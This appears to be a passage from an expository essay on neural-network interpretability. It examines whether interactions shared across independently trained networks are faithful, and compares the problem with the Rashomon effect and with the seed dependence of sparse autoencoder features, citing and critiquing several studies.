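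This proof is about the regression and applies to real training only as far as the two are alike. A classifier normally learns from whole inputs and their labels, not from the 1,024 masked versions or the outputs of the fully trained network. The proof also assumes that the noise is independent for different interactions and declines steadily. The first phase is treated more loosely, as the time the random initial interactions take to settle at the best fit for a high noise level.

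The predicted distributions matched the measured ones well. But Ren and colleagues took the final interactions from the finished network and chose the best-fitting σ² at each point in training, so the agreement concerns only how the strength spreads over the orders in between.

The proof assumes a fixed set of target interactions, which Ren and colleagues justify by citing earlier findings that different networks for the same task learn similar ones. The proof therefore can't be used as evidence for that similarity. It also doesn't explain why networks differ, because it covers only when a network acquires its complex interactions, not why it acquires those particular ones. Ren and colleagues note that the targets probably include overfitted interactions, and a second network could go through the same two phases with different targets.

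### A decline and a spindle

In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generalised from the phases. They argue that the total strength of generalisable interactions declines as the order rises, while the strength of non-generalisable interactions peaks at middle orders and is low at both ends.

Cheng and colleagues tested the second half of the claim by injecting features that should not generalise into trained image networks. In one experiment they added random numbers to the weights. In another they instead changed every pixel of the picture slightly, in whichever direction most affected the score. Both times the resulting changes in the interactions formed a spindle, which was larger when the disturbance was stronger. They then fitted the sum of a declining curve and a spindle to each network's interactions. The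 spindle part grew with the disturbance, while the declining part hardly changed.

This shows what random disturbances look like, but not whether overfitting looks the same. An overfitted network has learned particular details of particular examples, which is different from having random numbers in its weights. The spindle shape is also not very distinctive. The formula for it is essentially the number of possible sets of each order, with an adjustable width and height, so a spindle will appear whenever effects spread over those sets without much regard to order.

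A network that has to memorise something is a better test. In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) took three pictures from each of nine classes and gave all 27 the label of the tenth class. A network can hardly learn these false labels except by memorising the pictures. The researchers then selected the inputs with the highest average error during training, which were likely to include the mislabelled pictures. Most of these inputs had many high-order interactions with cancelling effects, whereas easy inputs had mainly low-order ones.

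Junpeng Zhang and colleagues also measured generalisation more directly, by comparing each interaction's average effect over training inputs with its average effect over test inputs. For each order, they added up the smaller of the two averages for every interaction and divided by the sum of the larger ones. The resulting similarity, which is 1 if the averages are identical, fell as the order rose in all four networks they tried.

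However, the averages for high orders may differ because of noise rather than overfitting. If both sets of averages were independent random numbers, their similarity would be about 0.17. Comparing one half of the training inputs with the other would give the proper benchmark for each order, because the network was trained on both halves and overfitting would not make them differ.

Cheng and colleagues state that their theory describes a trend across orders and can't classify individual interactions, so an interaction of order five may generalise even when one of order one doesn't. A user who deletes everything above order three from an explanation is therefore relying on an average, and may delete some interactions that generalise.

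(The word "order" has another meaning in some of this literature. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, report that middle orders are the weakest in trained networks, which sounds like the opposite of a spindle. They measure how much two variables add to each other when m other variables are visible, and call m the order. A simple AND interaction between two words then has the same strength at every order, so the two results don't conflict.)

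### Confusing samples

Junpeng Zhang and colleagues found the complex interactions of the second phase on only a minority of inputs, which they call confusing samples. To identify these, they calculate the average order of the interactions on each input, weighted by strength, and classify inputs with a high average as confusing. For example, if an image has a total strength of 3 at order one and 1 at order five, the average order is (3 × 1 + 1 × 5) / 4 = 2.

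Confusing samples are not always hard. The network answers some of them correctly and confidently because many simple interactions outweigh the ones that cancel each other out. Other inputs have a high error because the network has hardly any interactions for them.

One might expect certain pictures to be confusing for every network, because they are blurred or show an unusual object. Instead, two networks with similar accuracy usually had very different confusing samples, even if they had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. Junpeng Zhang and colleagues then looked for the part of the network that was responsible. They used ResNet-56, an image network, and BERT-Tiny, a small language model, and treated the first nine convolutional layers of the former and the first block of the latter as "low" layers. For each pair of networks they varied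 one thing and compared the average orders on test inputs:

| What differed between the two networks | Confusing samples |
|---|---|
| Low layers | very different |
| Training data | more similar |
| Starting weights of the high layers | similar |
| Architecture above the low layers (ResNet-56 and ResNet-32) | similar |

In the last three rows, both networks had the same low layers. In the training-data comparison, each ResNet-56 trained on 1,000 pictures and each BERT-Tiny on 2,000 sentences, and the two networks being compared had no training samples in common. Another experiment on pictures varied the number of shared layers. Sharing only the first layer was enough to make the confusing samples similar, even when the training data differed.

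If this is right, much of the difference between training runs arises in the network's very early layers. A plausible mechanism is that the high layers can use only the information that the low layers pass on. If the low layers blur the difference between a particular cat and the dogs, the high layers need a complicated combination of patches to classify that cat correctly. Another network whose low layers blur a different distinction will need a complicated combination for a different picture.

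The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Junpeng Zhang and colleagues present it as scatter plots, with one dot per input and no correlation coefficients, so it is hard to tell whether "completely different" sets overlap no more than chance or just less than one would expect. They also copied the low layers from networks that had already been trained. The experiments therefore show that the low layers' values matter. Tracing the differences to random starting weights requires the further argument that low layers are hard to train and so stay close to their starting values. The copied layers may also retain what they learned from other data, which would make the difference in training data look less important than it is. All these networks were trained adversarially, on slightly altered inputs, so ordinary networks may behave differently.

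The measurement may also bias the experiments toward this result. Junpeng Zhang and colleagues masked the features that the low layers output, not the pixels or words. Networks therefore had the same input variables only if they had the same low layers, and networks with different low layers could differ in the average order of their interactions for that reason alone. The experiment in which networks shared only the first layer is evidence against this objection, if the researchers also masked features after the ninth layer in that experiment.

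Two networks that find similar samples confusing also don't necessarily share interactions. Both may need complex interactions for the same picture but use entirely different sets of patches. The experiments did not count how many interactions the networks had in common, so they explain which inputs produce complex interactions, but not which interactions those are.

Even so, the result suggests that averages for shared interactions may hide differences between inputs. Two networks that share 40 per cent of their effect on average may share 40 per cent on every input, or most of it on ordinary inputs and very little on those that confuse one of them. Lou and colleagues' comparison found large differences between prompts, which suggests the second possibility, at least for language models.

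### Which interactions survive pruning

If the unshared interactions are leftovers of one training run, a network should be able to lose them without much harm. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* examines this by deleting parameters from trained networks, either gradually or one module at a time. Low orders here means one to three. The last column gives the part of the removed strength that cancels out:

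| Parameters removed | Performance | Low-order effect kept | High-order effect kept | Removed effect that cancels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small share | accuracy stays at 92% | 82% | 30% | 96% |
| A larger share | accuracy falls to 10% | 10% | 1% | 75% |
| An unimportant module | hardly changes | 70% | 15% | 92% |
| An important module | clearly worse | 40% | 10% | 80% |

The first two rows are for ResNet-56 and VGG-19 on a data set with ten classes, so an accuracy of 10 per cent is no better than guessing. The networks kept working as long as they kept most of their low-order interactions, and lost their accuracy when they lost those interactions.

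Cancelling interactions can disappear without harm largely because the score for a complete picture is the sum of all the effects. If the removed effects have a total strength of 10 and 96 per cent of it cancels, the score changes by 0.4. If 75 per cent cancels, it changes by 2.5. Test accuracy depends on complete pictures, so it would hardly change if cancelling interactions were lost, even if they were important whenever part of the picture is hidden.

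Removing an unimportant module eliminated about 30 per cent of a network's low-order effect but only about 10 per cent of the effect that the network shared with an independently trained one. For important modules, the losses were 60 per cent of the low-order effect and 35 per cent of the shared effect. Shared interactions therefore seem to survive better than low-order interactions in general, as we would expect if they were more firmly anchored in the network. But size could also explain the difference. An interaction must exceed a threshold in both networks to count as shared, and both before and after pruning to count as surviving, so large effects are more likely to meet both criteria.

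In preliminary work, the pruning study also trained two networks together and penalised interactions that did not transfer between them. The interactions then generalised better, and the networks tolerated more pruning. This is more informative than a correlation because the experiment directly changed the amount of sharing.

### Generalising and recurring

Much of this evidence is about whether interactions carry over from training inputs to test inputs, which is different from whether they carry over from one network to another. An interaction can do either without the other. If every training picture of a horse has a photographer's watermark, several networks may learn to rely on the watermark, and they will all share an interaction that fails on new pictures. Conversely, an interaction between a motorbike's wheels may work well on new motorbikes even if another network relies on the handlebars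 instead.

The confusing samples are evidence that the second case is common. The networks had similar accuracy, so they generalised about equally well, but they used complex interactions for different pictures. Networks can therefore generalise well even when their interactions overlap little.

He et al.'s baseline-network test combines the two properties, so it can't distinguish an overfitted interaction from a sound one that the baseline happened not to use.

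Evidence about one property is still some evidence about the other. High-order interactions are less similar both between networks and between training and test inputs, so it is reasonable to suspect that a complex interaction found in only one network comes from overfitting. But high-order effects are also sensitive, which would lower both similarities even without overfitting. The two measures may agree partly because this sensitivity affects them both.

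Researchers should be able to test whether the interactions that networks do not share are overfitted, at least for inputs with corresponding parts, such as motorbikes. For each interaction of a network, they could check whether it is salient as often on test objects as on training objects, and whether a second network trained on the same objects also has it. If interactions that fail one check usually fail the other, even among interactions of the same order and strength, we can learn a good deal about what networks share from studies of overfitting. If not, an interaction's absence from other networks is weak evidence that it is overfitted.

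## Does being shared by other networks make an interaction faithful?

Lu Chen and colleagues think it does. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The primitive patterns of a network's knowledge should transfer to other networks trained for the same task.
2. An interaction that only one network has is probably overfitted.
3. So shared interactions are more faithful than unshared ones.

They also draw a stronger conclusion, which makes sharing both necessary and sufficient for faithfulness. An interaction that researchers can consistently extract from different networks "can be considered as a faithful concept", and one that they can't doesn't appear to be, even when the interactions are few and match the outputs.

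Lu Chen and colleagues give no argument for the premise about transfer, which they describe as commonly held. The premise about overfitting has some support, but mainly for complex interactions and only on average. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if "faithful" means something like "not overfitted", because an overfitted interaction is still part of what the network computes.

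An appendix to the same paper uses "faithful" differently. There, interactions are faithful if they accurately match how this network responds to the chosen words, regardless of whether other networks share them.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

Researchers studying feature importance had already run into this ambiguity. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Hugh Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of calculating Shapley values. Both require the model's average output when some features are unknown. The interventional method fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, while the observational method uses values that usually occur with the known ones.

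The interventional and observational methods can disagree about whether a feature matters at all. Hugh Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model never received body mass index, so the interventional method gives that feature an importance of zero. The observational method gives it some importance because it is correlated with features the model uses.

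The better answer depends on who is asking. Someone whom a bank has refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model did. Hugh Chen and colleagues tested this on real loan data by setting each applicant's features to their average values, starting with the most important. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the observational one. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug's effect doesn't care which of several correlated genes a model happened to pick. To test this case, the researchers simulated a drug's effect from 40 out of 1,000 genes and tried to find those genes by explaining a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The observational ranking found more of the 40.

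*ExplainerPFN* (2026) still describes the distinction as a well-known tension. It proposes estimating feature importance without any access to the model, so the explanation can at best be true to the data.

Interactions normally describe the model rather than the data, because replacing a word with a fixed baseline ignores which words usually occur together. Requiring other networks to share an interaction is an attempt to use it to learn about the data. There is a more direct way to do this, which the earlier film review example can illustrate. Two networks recognise positive reviews perfectly, each from a different word, and every positive review contains both words while no negative review contains either. With a fixed baseline, the networks share no interactions. We also assume that half of all reviews are positive and that each network outputs 1 if it finds its word and 0 otherwise.

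If the masked words are filled in as the observational method would, both networks have an average output of 0.5 for a positive review when neither word is visible and 1 as soon as either is. Both networks therefore have the same single interaction, an OR between the two words with an effect of 0.5. This interaction describes both networks wrongly, because each of them ignores one of the words. It does describe the reviews correctly, since either word is enough to recognise a positive one.

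Interactions can also describe a model correctly but tell us nothing about the target. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) construct two features that are always equal and unrelated to the target, and a model that predicts the first minus the second. Because the features are equal, the model always predicts 0 on the original data. Shuffling one feature breaks the equality and raises the average squared error from 1 to 3, so the feature looks important. Similarly, if both features are 1 and the baseline is 0, their AND effects are 1 and −1, even though neither feature is related to the target.

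### Four kinds of interaction

Whether an interaction is shared can therefore come apart from both kinds of faithfulness:

| Where the interaction comes from | Shared by other networks | Faithful to its network | True of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real regularity that all the networks use | yes | yes | yes |
| A shortcut in their common training data | yes | yes | only of the training data |
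| An exception that one network memorised | no | yes | no |
| An artefact of the AND-OR split | usually not | only as one of several equally good descriptions | no |

Sharing is a good guide to the real regularity and usually exposes the artefact. The shortcut and the memorised exception are the problem cases.

A widely used collection of real and fake news articles contains a documented example of a shortcut. Its real articles all come from Reuters, and its fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the name "Reuters" in 99.2 per cent of the real articles and 0.04 per cent of the fake ones. Simple linear models and DistilBERT, a small language model, all classify the articles almost perfectly. On LIAR, a separate collection of short claims labelled for truth, all three models that Verma tested ranked true and false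 claims barely better than chance, scoring 0.54 to 0.57 where guessing gives 0.5. Some of the drop may come from switching from whole articles to short claims, but models that had learned to recognise falsehood should surely have done better.

Verma did not extract interactions, but networks trained on the original collection would very probably share interactions involving the word "Reuters", and these would be faithful concepts by Lu Chen and colleagues' criterion. Training the second network on different articles from the same collection wouldn't prevent this, because those articles also contain the agency's name. The experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of Tiny-ImageNet has the same weakness, because interactions that reflect a quirk of the whole dataset would pass their test. Detecting such a quirk would require training the second network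 on images that other people had collected in a different way.

The news articles also raise the possibility that a network uses a shortcut that is missing from every list of salient interactions, shared or not. When Verma removed the agency's name, the topic labels and the duplicate articles, a linear model's F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Even after Verma deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights, the score was 0.926. The remaining shortcut is the agency's house style, which runs through the whole text, so a network might encode it as many small effects, none of them above the threshold for a salient interaction.

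Shared shortcuts also occur outside old text collections. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identified 124 misleading patterns in questions about images and tested 15 vision-language models. Even the best models often relied on these patterns.

Suppose a bank's network calculates the log-odds that an applicant will default. The interactions it shares with other networks add up to −1, a risk of 27 per cent. The network has also memorised an interaction that the other networks lack, between the applicant's postcode and profession, because two people with that combination defaulted in its training data. This interaction adds 2.5, which raises the total to 1.5 and the risk to 82 per cent, so the bank refuses the loan.

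An explanation that contained only shared interactions would account for an approval, but the bank refused. The unshared interaction is the reason for the refusal, and an auditor most needs to find it because it is probably unjustified. The same goes for a trigger that an attacker has planted in one network's training data. If the interaction is overfitted, that is a flaw in the network rather than in the explanation, which would be worse without it.

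The example is invented, but unshared interactions can have a large effect in real networks. In the Tiny-ImageNet experiment, keeping only the shared interactions would discard 57 per cent of the positive effect. The remaining interactions would no longer match the network's outputs, and that match was the original reason for trusting interactions.

When several lists are tied for sparsest, as with x1 + x2, the optimiser may report a pair of words where two single words would do equally well. This artefact isn't exactly false, because the list that contains it matches every output, but it doesn't show that the network treats the two words as a unit.

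### What can be said for sharing

Lu Chen and colleagues' criterion works best for detecting artefacts of the extraction. An arbitrary choice in one extraction is unlikely to recur in a separate extraction from another network, so an interaction that does recur probably reflects something in the outputs. This holds only if the extractions are independent. Two optimisers that both start with every γ at zero may make the same arbitrary choice, and joint extraction deliberately makes the choices together. Repeating the extraction on the same network from several starting points, and checking which interactions recur, also detects artefacts and takes less computation. It also keeps the memorised exceptions, which a comparison with other networks discards.

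A second defence of requiring interactions to transfer between networks rests on the meaning of "knowledge". A pupil who memorises a misprint in the answer key has not learned any arithmetic by doing so, although the misprint explains the pupil's answer. If knowledge is whatever would survive a change of network, the requirement is reasonable, and the biologist looking for genes also wants patterns that would survive such a change. I(S) would still be correct for an interaction that isn't shared, but that interaction wouldn't count as knowledge.

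I think this is the best reading of the paper, but the paper doesn't keep to it.

Lu Chen and colleagues write in their conclusion that shared interactions are more likely to be "the underlying primitives that shape the DNN's output". This claim is about one network's output, so the interactions other networks encode are irrelevant to it.

The best empirical support for the criterion comes from outside the work on interactions. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) simulated data with known relationships, trained many models of about equal accuracy and explained them with two standard feature-importance methods. Explanations that agreed across models were much more likely to match the true relationships in the data, especially in how they ranked the features. Agreement between the models' predictions was less informative.

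But "true" here means true of the process that generated the training data, so a shortcut in that process would have counted as a success. Wang and colleagues found that about 42.5 per cent of the 181 papers they reviewed treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data. They recommend using such explanations to propose hypotheses, never to confirm them.

*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), which measured how similarly 18 public models represent chest X-rays, is less encouraging. Models that agreed more with the others were not significantly better at supporting a diagnosis (the correlation was −0.185), though with only 18 models the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. It also compared individual models, whereas Wang and colleagues compared data sets on which models agree to data sets on which they don't. Agreement could be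 a good sign about a data set without being a good sign about any particular model.

Agreement between networks is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong in one data set, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. This is a problem for Lu Chen and colleagues' suggestion that large language models share more interactions because they are better at forgetting incorrect ones, since large models may also be better at learning the same mistakes.

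*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and names overlapping training data as a possible cause. These correlations are weaker evidence of similarity between the models than they seem, because each error is a forecast minus the actual outcome. All three models are compared with the same outcome, so their errors would be correlated even if the models had nothing in common.

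Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate model can't establish how the phenomenon works. Accuracy depends only on outcomes, and the explanation depends only on the model, so neither tests the mechanism behind the phenomenon. Adding nine more networks doesn't change this, because experimenters check those only against outcomes too. Oh and Jin would want evidence of the mechanism from independent theory or an experiment on the phenomenon.

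Their conclusion applies to claims about causes and mechanisms, but "true of the task" can mean something more modest, such as only that two words together predict a positive review. Testing that claim on new reviews from another source can settle it, and is more direct than checking whether a second network has learned the same thing.

### Interactions as a projection

An interaction may also be faithful to the network in a weaker sense, by correctly describing its outputs on masked inputs, without being faithful in the stronger sense of corresponding to a step in its computation. Zhang and colleagues accept this. They concede that other representations are possible and write that their work "simply projects" the patterns a network encodes onto the space of interactions. They recommend treating interactions as an analytical lens.

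This concession limits what sharing can show, because two networks can share an interaction while computing it differently. The projection can also create an interaction. Suppose that two words each add 2 to a classifier's log-odds, starting from 0. The pair has no AND effect on the log-odds. But the corresponding probabilities are 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with either word alone, and 0.98 with both, which gives the pair an AND effect of about −0.28. If researchers used probabilities for every network, this interaction could appear in all of them and count as shared, even though it came from the choice of scale.

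Yet the same paper's abstract presents transfer between models as a demonstration that interactions are faithful. Given the concession, it would be better to conclude that different networks have similar projections. This finding is still interesting, and it doesn't depend on whether the networks work in similar ways internally.

Zhang and colleagues also hope that people will one day inspect and adjust a network's interactions directly. Anyone who tries this will need to see the ones that other networks don't share, since those are presumably the first they would consider adjusting.

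### How many networks?

A shared interaction must be salient in every network compared, so the result depends heavily on the number of networks. Suppose each training run independently produces a certain interaction with probability 0.8. Two networks both have it with probability 0.64, and ten networks all have it with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11. A pattern that four out of five networks learn would therefore usually fail the test if ten networks were compared.

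The overlap score falls for the same reason. On average, a network with 50 such interactions shares 40 with one other network, but fewer than seven with all nine others.

A less brittle approach is to count how many networks have the interaction. The table compares the strict rule with a rule that requires at least seven networks out of ten:

| Chance that one network has the interaction | Both of two networks | All of ten | At least seven of ten |
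|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 60% | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 11% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.1% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 9% | less than 0.001% | 1% |

Requiring an interaction to appear in at least seven of ten networks keeps most of the common interactions and removes nearly all of the rare ones. The published studies compare only two networks, which keeps fewer of the common interactions and removes fewer of the rare ones. The threshold of seven is arbitrary, so it would be better to report the frequency itself. If the true frequency is 0.8, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.13 with ten networks and 0.04 with a hundred. Adding networks therefore makes the estimate more precise, although it also shortens the strict list of interactions found in every network.

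Zhang and colleagues rank the interactions in their dictionaries by how often they are salient across the inputs of a category, without requiring an interaction to appear in every motorbike input. It is odd to be much stricter about how many networks must share an interaction.

The calculation assumes separate training runs and separate extractions. Joint extraction would make the ten lists more similar and inflate the frequency. The frequency should also be computed separately for each input, since confusing samples differ from network to network.

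How often an interaction appears also depends on which networks are compared. Ten copies of BERT-base with different random starts show how often that design, trained on those reviews, produces the interaction. The frequency across ten different architectures may be very different. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared feature importance across equally accurate models trained on the same data. Models of the same class agreed perfectly, but models of different classes, such as linear models and decision trees, often disagreed. A researcher who compares only similar models could therefore find a frequency of 1 for an interaction that depends entirely on the kind of model.

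The fraction of networks that share an interaction is not a measure of truth. "Reuters" would probably score close to 1 in networks trained on the news collection, and the bank's interaction between postcode and profession would score 0.1 if one network in ten had it. But the fraction can be printed next to each effect, with every interaction kept on the list. The bank's auditor would then see that nine comparable networks lack an interaction with an effect of 2.5, and would know where to start investigating.

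## Do other explanations of a single model have the same problem?

Other explanations also change when researchers train another model or repeat the extraction. Statisticians have long known that equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. More recently, researchers who study the inside of networks have found that their tools can produce different explanations of the same network. Some of the experiments changed the model and others changed only the explanation method, so they are relevant to different parts of the problem with interactions.

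### Equally accurate models

Many models can predict about equally well while depending on different information. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) found a way to measure it in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. Their Rashomon set contains every model in a chosen class whose expected loss (a measure of error, such as average squared error) is at most ε above that of a reference model.

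To find out how much a model relies on a feature, they scramble the feature by giving each case the value of another, randomly chosen case. Then

model reliance = (expected loss with the feature scrambled) / (expected loss with the feature intact).

A reliance of 1 means that the model's loss stays the same without the feature, and a reliance of 2 means that the loss doubles. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the Rashomon set.

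This range can be wide even if ε is zero. Suppose two features, x1 and x2, are always equal and have a variance of 1, and the outcome is their common value plus noise that also has a variance of 1. Every model of the form w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2 makes the same predictions and has a squared error of 1. Scrambling x1 makes the error 1 + 2w², so the reliance on x1 is 1 if w is 0, 1.5 if w is 0.5, and 3 if w is 1. If w must be between 0 and 1, the model class reliance is 1 to 3. If w can be any number, the range has no upper limit, and a w of 10 gives a reliance of 201. The range therefore depends on the class of models as well as on the data.

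Fisher and colleagues used the method on COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They couldn't inspect the system, so they asked how much any accurate imitation of its scores could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate imitation in the class of models they considered relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

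Fisher and colleagues want the range to reflect the prediction problem rather than one analyst's choices, so they mostly want to learn about the task. They could calculate the range for linear models and some more flexible ones, but called calculating it for neural networks an open problem.

### The interaction cloud

In *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to interactions. They argue that a single model's interactions may not be trustworthy, because an accurate model need not preserve the true interactions and other accurate models may have different ones. Chen and colleagues made nearly the same criticism in their paper at the same conference.

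Their example is the quadratic equation ax² + bx + c = 0. One model always returns the root with a plus sign before the square root, and another always returns the root with a minus sign. Both are correct, but a, b and c interact differently in them. This example is a little too easy, since the two models return different roots for the same equation. The harder case is two models that agree on every complete input but still have different interactions. A second example is closer to this case, with a linear model that has no interactions and a neural network that performs just as well but may have some.

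For a pair of features, Li and colleagues define the interaction score as the rise in loss from scrambling both features, minus the rises from scrambling each of them alone. Written out, this is

L(both scrambled) − L(only the first scrambled) − L(only the second scrambled) + L(neither scrambled).

For a pair of features, this is the AND formula with the loss in place of the network's output and all other features in the fixed background. For three or more features the formulas differ, because Li and colleagues subtract only the effects of single features, so their score still includes the effects of pairs. Their score is also averaged over a data set, whereas I(S) describes one input.

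Nobody can search the whole Rashomon set of a neural network, so the method starts from one trained network and multiplies each feature by an adjustable number before it enters the network. It moves this number up or down in small steps until the loss exceeds the limit, and counts every rescaled copy along the way as another model in the set. The scores of all the copies form the "cloud".

They tried this on the records of 7,214 defendants in Florida, with ε at 0.05, and compared it with two other ways of collecting accurate models. One perturbs the network's weights, and the other trains the network from new starting weights. For three of the 15 pairs of features, the lowest and highest scores were as follows, in millionths of a unit of loss:

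| Pair of features | Rescaled inputs | Perturbed weights | New starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| age and race | −890 to 2,069 | −260 to 113 | −8 to 6 |
| prior crimes and juvenile crime | −6,800 to 2,592 | −190 to 220 | −21 to 19 |
| gender and current charge | −13,620 to 3,708 | −350 to 211 | −20 to 16 |

All 15 ranges include zero under every method, so the same pair raises the loss in some models and lowers it in other, equally accurate ones. Li and colleagues conclude that interactions can vary dramatically among such models, and they mark the widest ranges as the best results.

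Only the last column comes from changing the network's own starting weights, and its ranges are 200 to 480 times narrower than those in the first column. A rescaled copy shows that an accurate model with a given interaction could exist, but not that training would ever produce one. Someone who wonders whether a second training run would yield the same explanation needs to know what training would produce.

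The rescaling may also miss models that training produces. If the original network only adds up its features, so does every rescaled copy, even though features may interact in other networks with the same loss. Li and colleagues argue that some rescaled copy can represent any model in the set, but they match the models only by loss, and two models with the same loss may have different interactions.

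The narrow ranges in the last column also do not prove that the retrained networks agree about each defendant. If a pair of features raises the loss for half of the defendants and lowers it for the other half, the average is near zero no matter which defendants are in which half. Junpeng Zhang and colleagues found networks whose complex interactions fall on different inputs, and such networks could have almost identical average scores.

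### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites another network's internal activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. If h is the list of activations at one point in the network, the autoencoder approximates it as

h ≈ b + z1·e1 + z2·e2 + …,

where b is a constant, the e's are the directions and the z's are their strengths, nearly all of them zero. Training reduces the error of this approximation and keeps the number of active features small. The older ReLU design does so by penalising the strengths, and the TopK design by keeping only the k largest. The result resembles a list of interactions in being both accurate and short.

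In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the language model, the data and the order of the data fixed, and changed only the autoencoder's random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42 per cent of about 32,000 features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent of 131,000 features were shared.

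These figures are higher than the 11 to 21 per cent that Chen and colleagues found for two extractions from one BERT network. The difference is larger than it looks, because two random lists of interactions already overlap by about 10 per cent, whereas two random directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never reach a similarity of 0.7. Even so, most features depended on the seed. When one autoencoder was compared with eight others, about 35 per cent of its features still had no counterpart in any of them.

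A feature can have a sensible description and still lack a close match in the other autoencoder. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. Its counterpart in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

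Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the autoencoder's loss function, which is not convex and has many local minima. The sparsity loss for interactions is convex, so better optimisation can remove every disagreement except ties between solutions with equal loss. Later experiments showed that more training reduces the disagreement between autoencoders only up to a point.

### How bad is the seed dependence?

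Earlier reports had been more reassuring. An appendix to *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) described autoencoder training as robust to the choice between two seeds. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are also optimistic in the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They again changed only the autoencoder's seed and reached an average similarity of 0.80 between the paired features of TopK autoencoders on Pythia 160M.

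An average similarity of 0.80 can't be compared directly with 42 per cent of features being shared, because the two numbers measure different things. The average would be 0.80 if every pair had a similarity of 0.80, but also if a third of the pairs were identical and the rest fell just below the threshold of 0.7. So anything from about a third to all of the features could be shared. Song and colleagues also picked the settings of each design that gave the highest consistency, and used half as many features. Similarity in their results varied widely with how common the features were, from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common.

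Paulo and Belrose found more overlap, and so more stability, with ReLU than with TopK, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. Part of the reason may be that Song and colleagues' ReLU autoencoders had many rarely active features, which lower an average over all features.

Song and colleagues also offer a theory of when features should be unique. It requires the spark condition, which is that no two different combinations of at most k features produce the same activations. If two autoencoders meet this condition, use k features at a time and reproduce enough data exactly, they must have learned the same features, apart from order and scale. For 16 features with three active at a time, the theorem requires 940,800 examples. In their simulation with those settings, the TopK autoencoder recovered the true features with a similarity of 0.97 from only 50,000 examples.

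The spark condition also explains why the AND-OR split is ambiguous. The sum x1 + x2 has two equally short descriptions, so a vocabulary of AND and OR interactions violates the condition even when only two interactions are active at a time. No amount of data or optimisation can remove the ambiguity.

In another simulation, Song and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 160 features on data generated from 80 true features. The learned features matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but features from two runs matched each other with an average of only 0.77. They explain that several learned features can match one true feature well, and each run may settle on different ones. The two averages are not fully comparable, because the first covers only the 80 best matches and the second covers all 160 features. Still, a run can recover the true features and disagree with another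 run about many of the features it learns, so a feature's absence from a second run is weak evidence against it.

### How often a feature comes back

The most detailed study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, again changing only their starting weights. For each feature, it calculated the fraction of other runs in which a similar one appeared. With 64 active features, about 52 per cent were "stable", meaning they appeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent were "unstable", appearing in at most 5 per cent.

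The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Automatic descriptions mentioned word fragments for 39 per cent of the unstable features and 11 per cent of the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for the difference in activity, but removing the unstable features still harmed the reconstruction much less.

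But the unstable features lay mostly in a part of the activation space that was similar in every run, so they were not just noise. The runs differed in the directions that described that part. Similarly, any two directions in a plane that are not parallel can describe every point in it. In a simulation, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 true features in one plane. Those 20 were recovered only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 were recovered almost always. The same ambiguity arises with x1 + x2, where the outputs determine the total but not how it is divided among interactions. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that the simulation does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

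The unstable share fell with more training and levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that an autoencoder can work well without having reproducible features.

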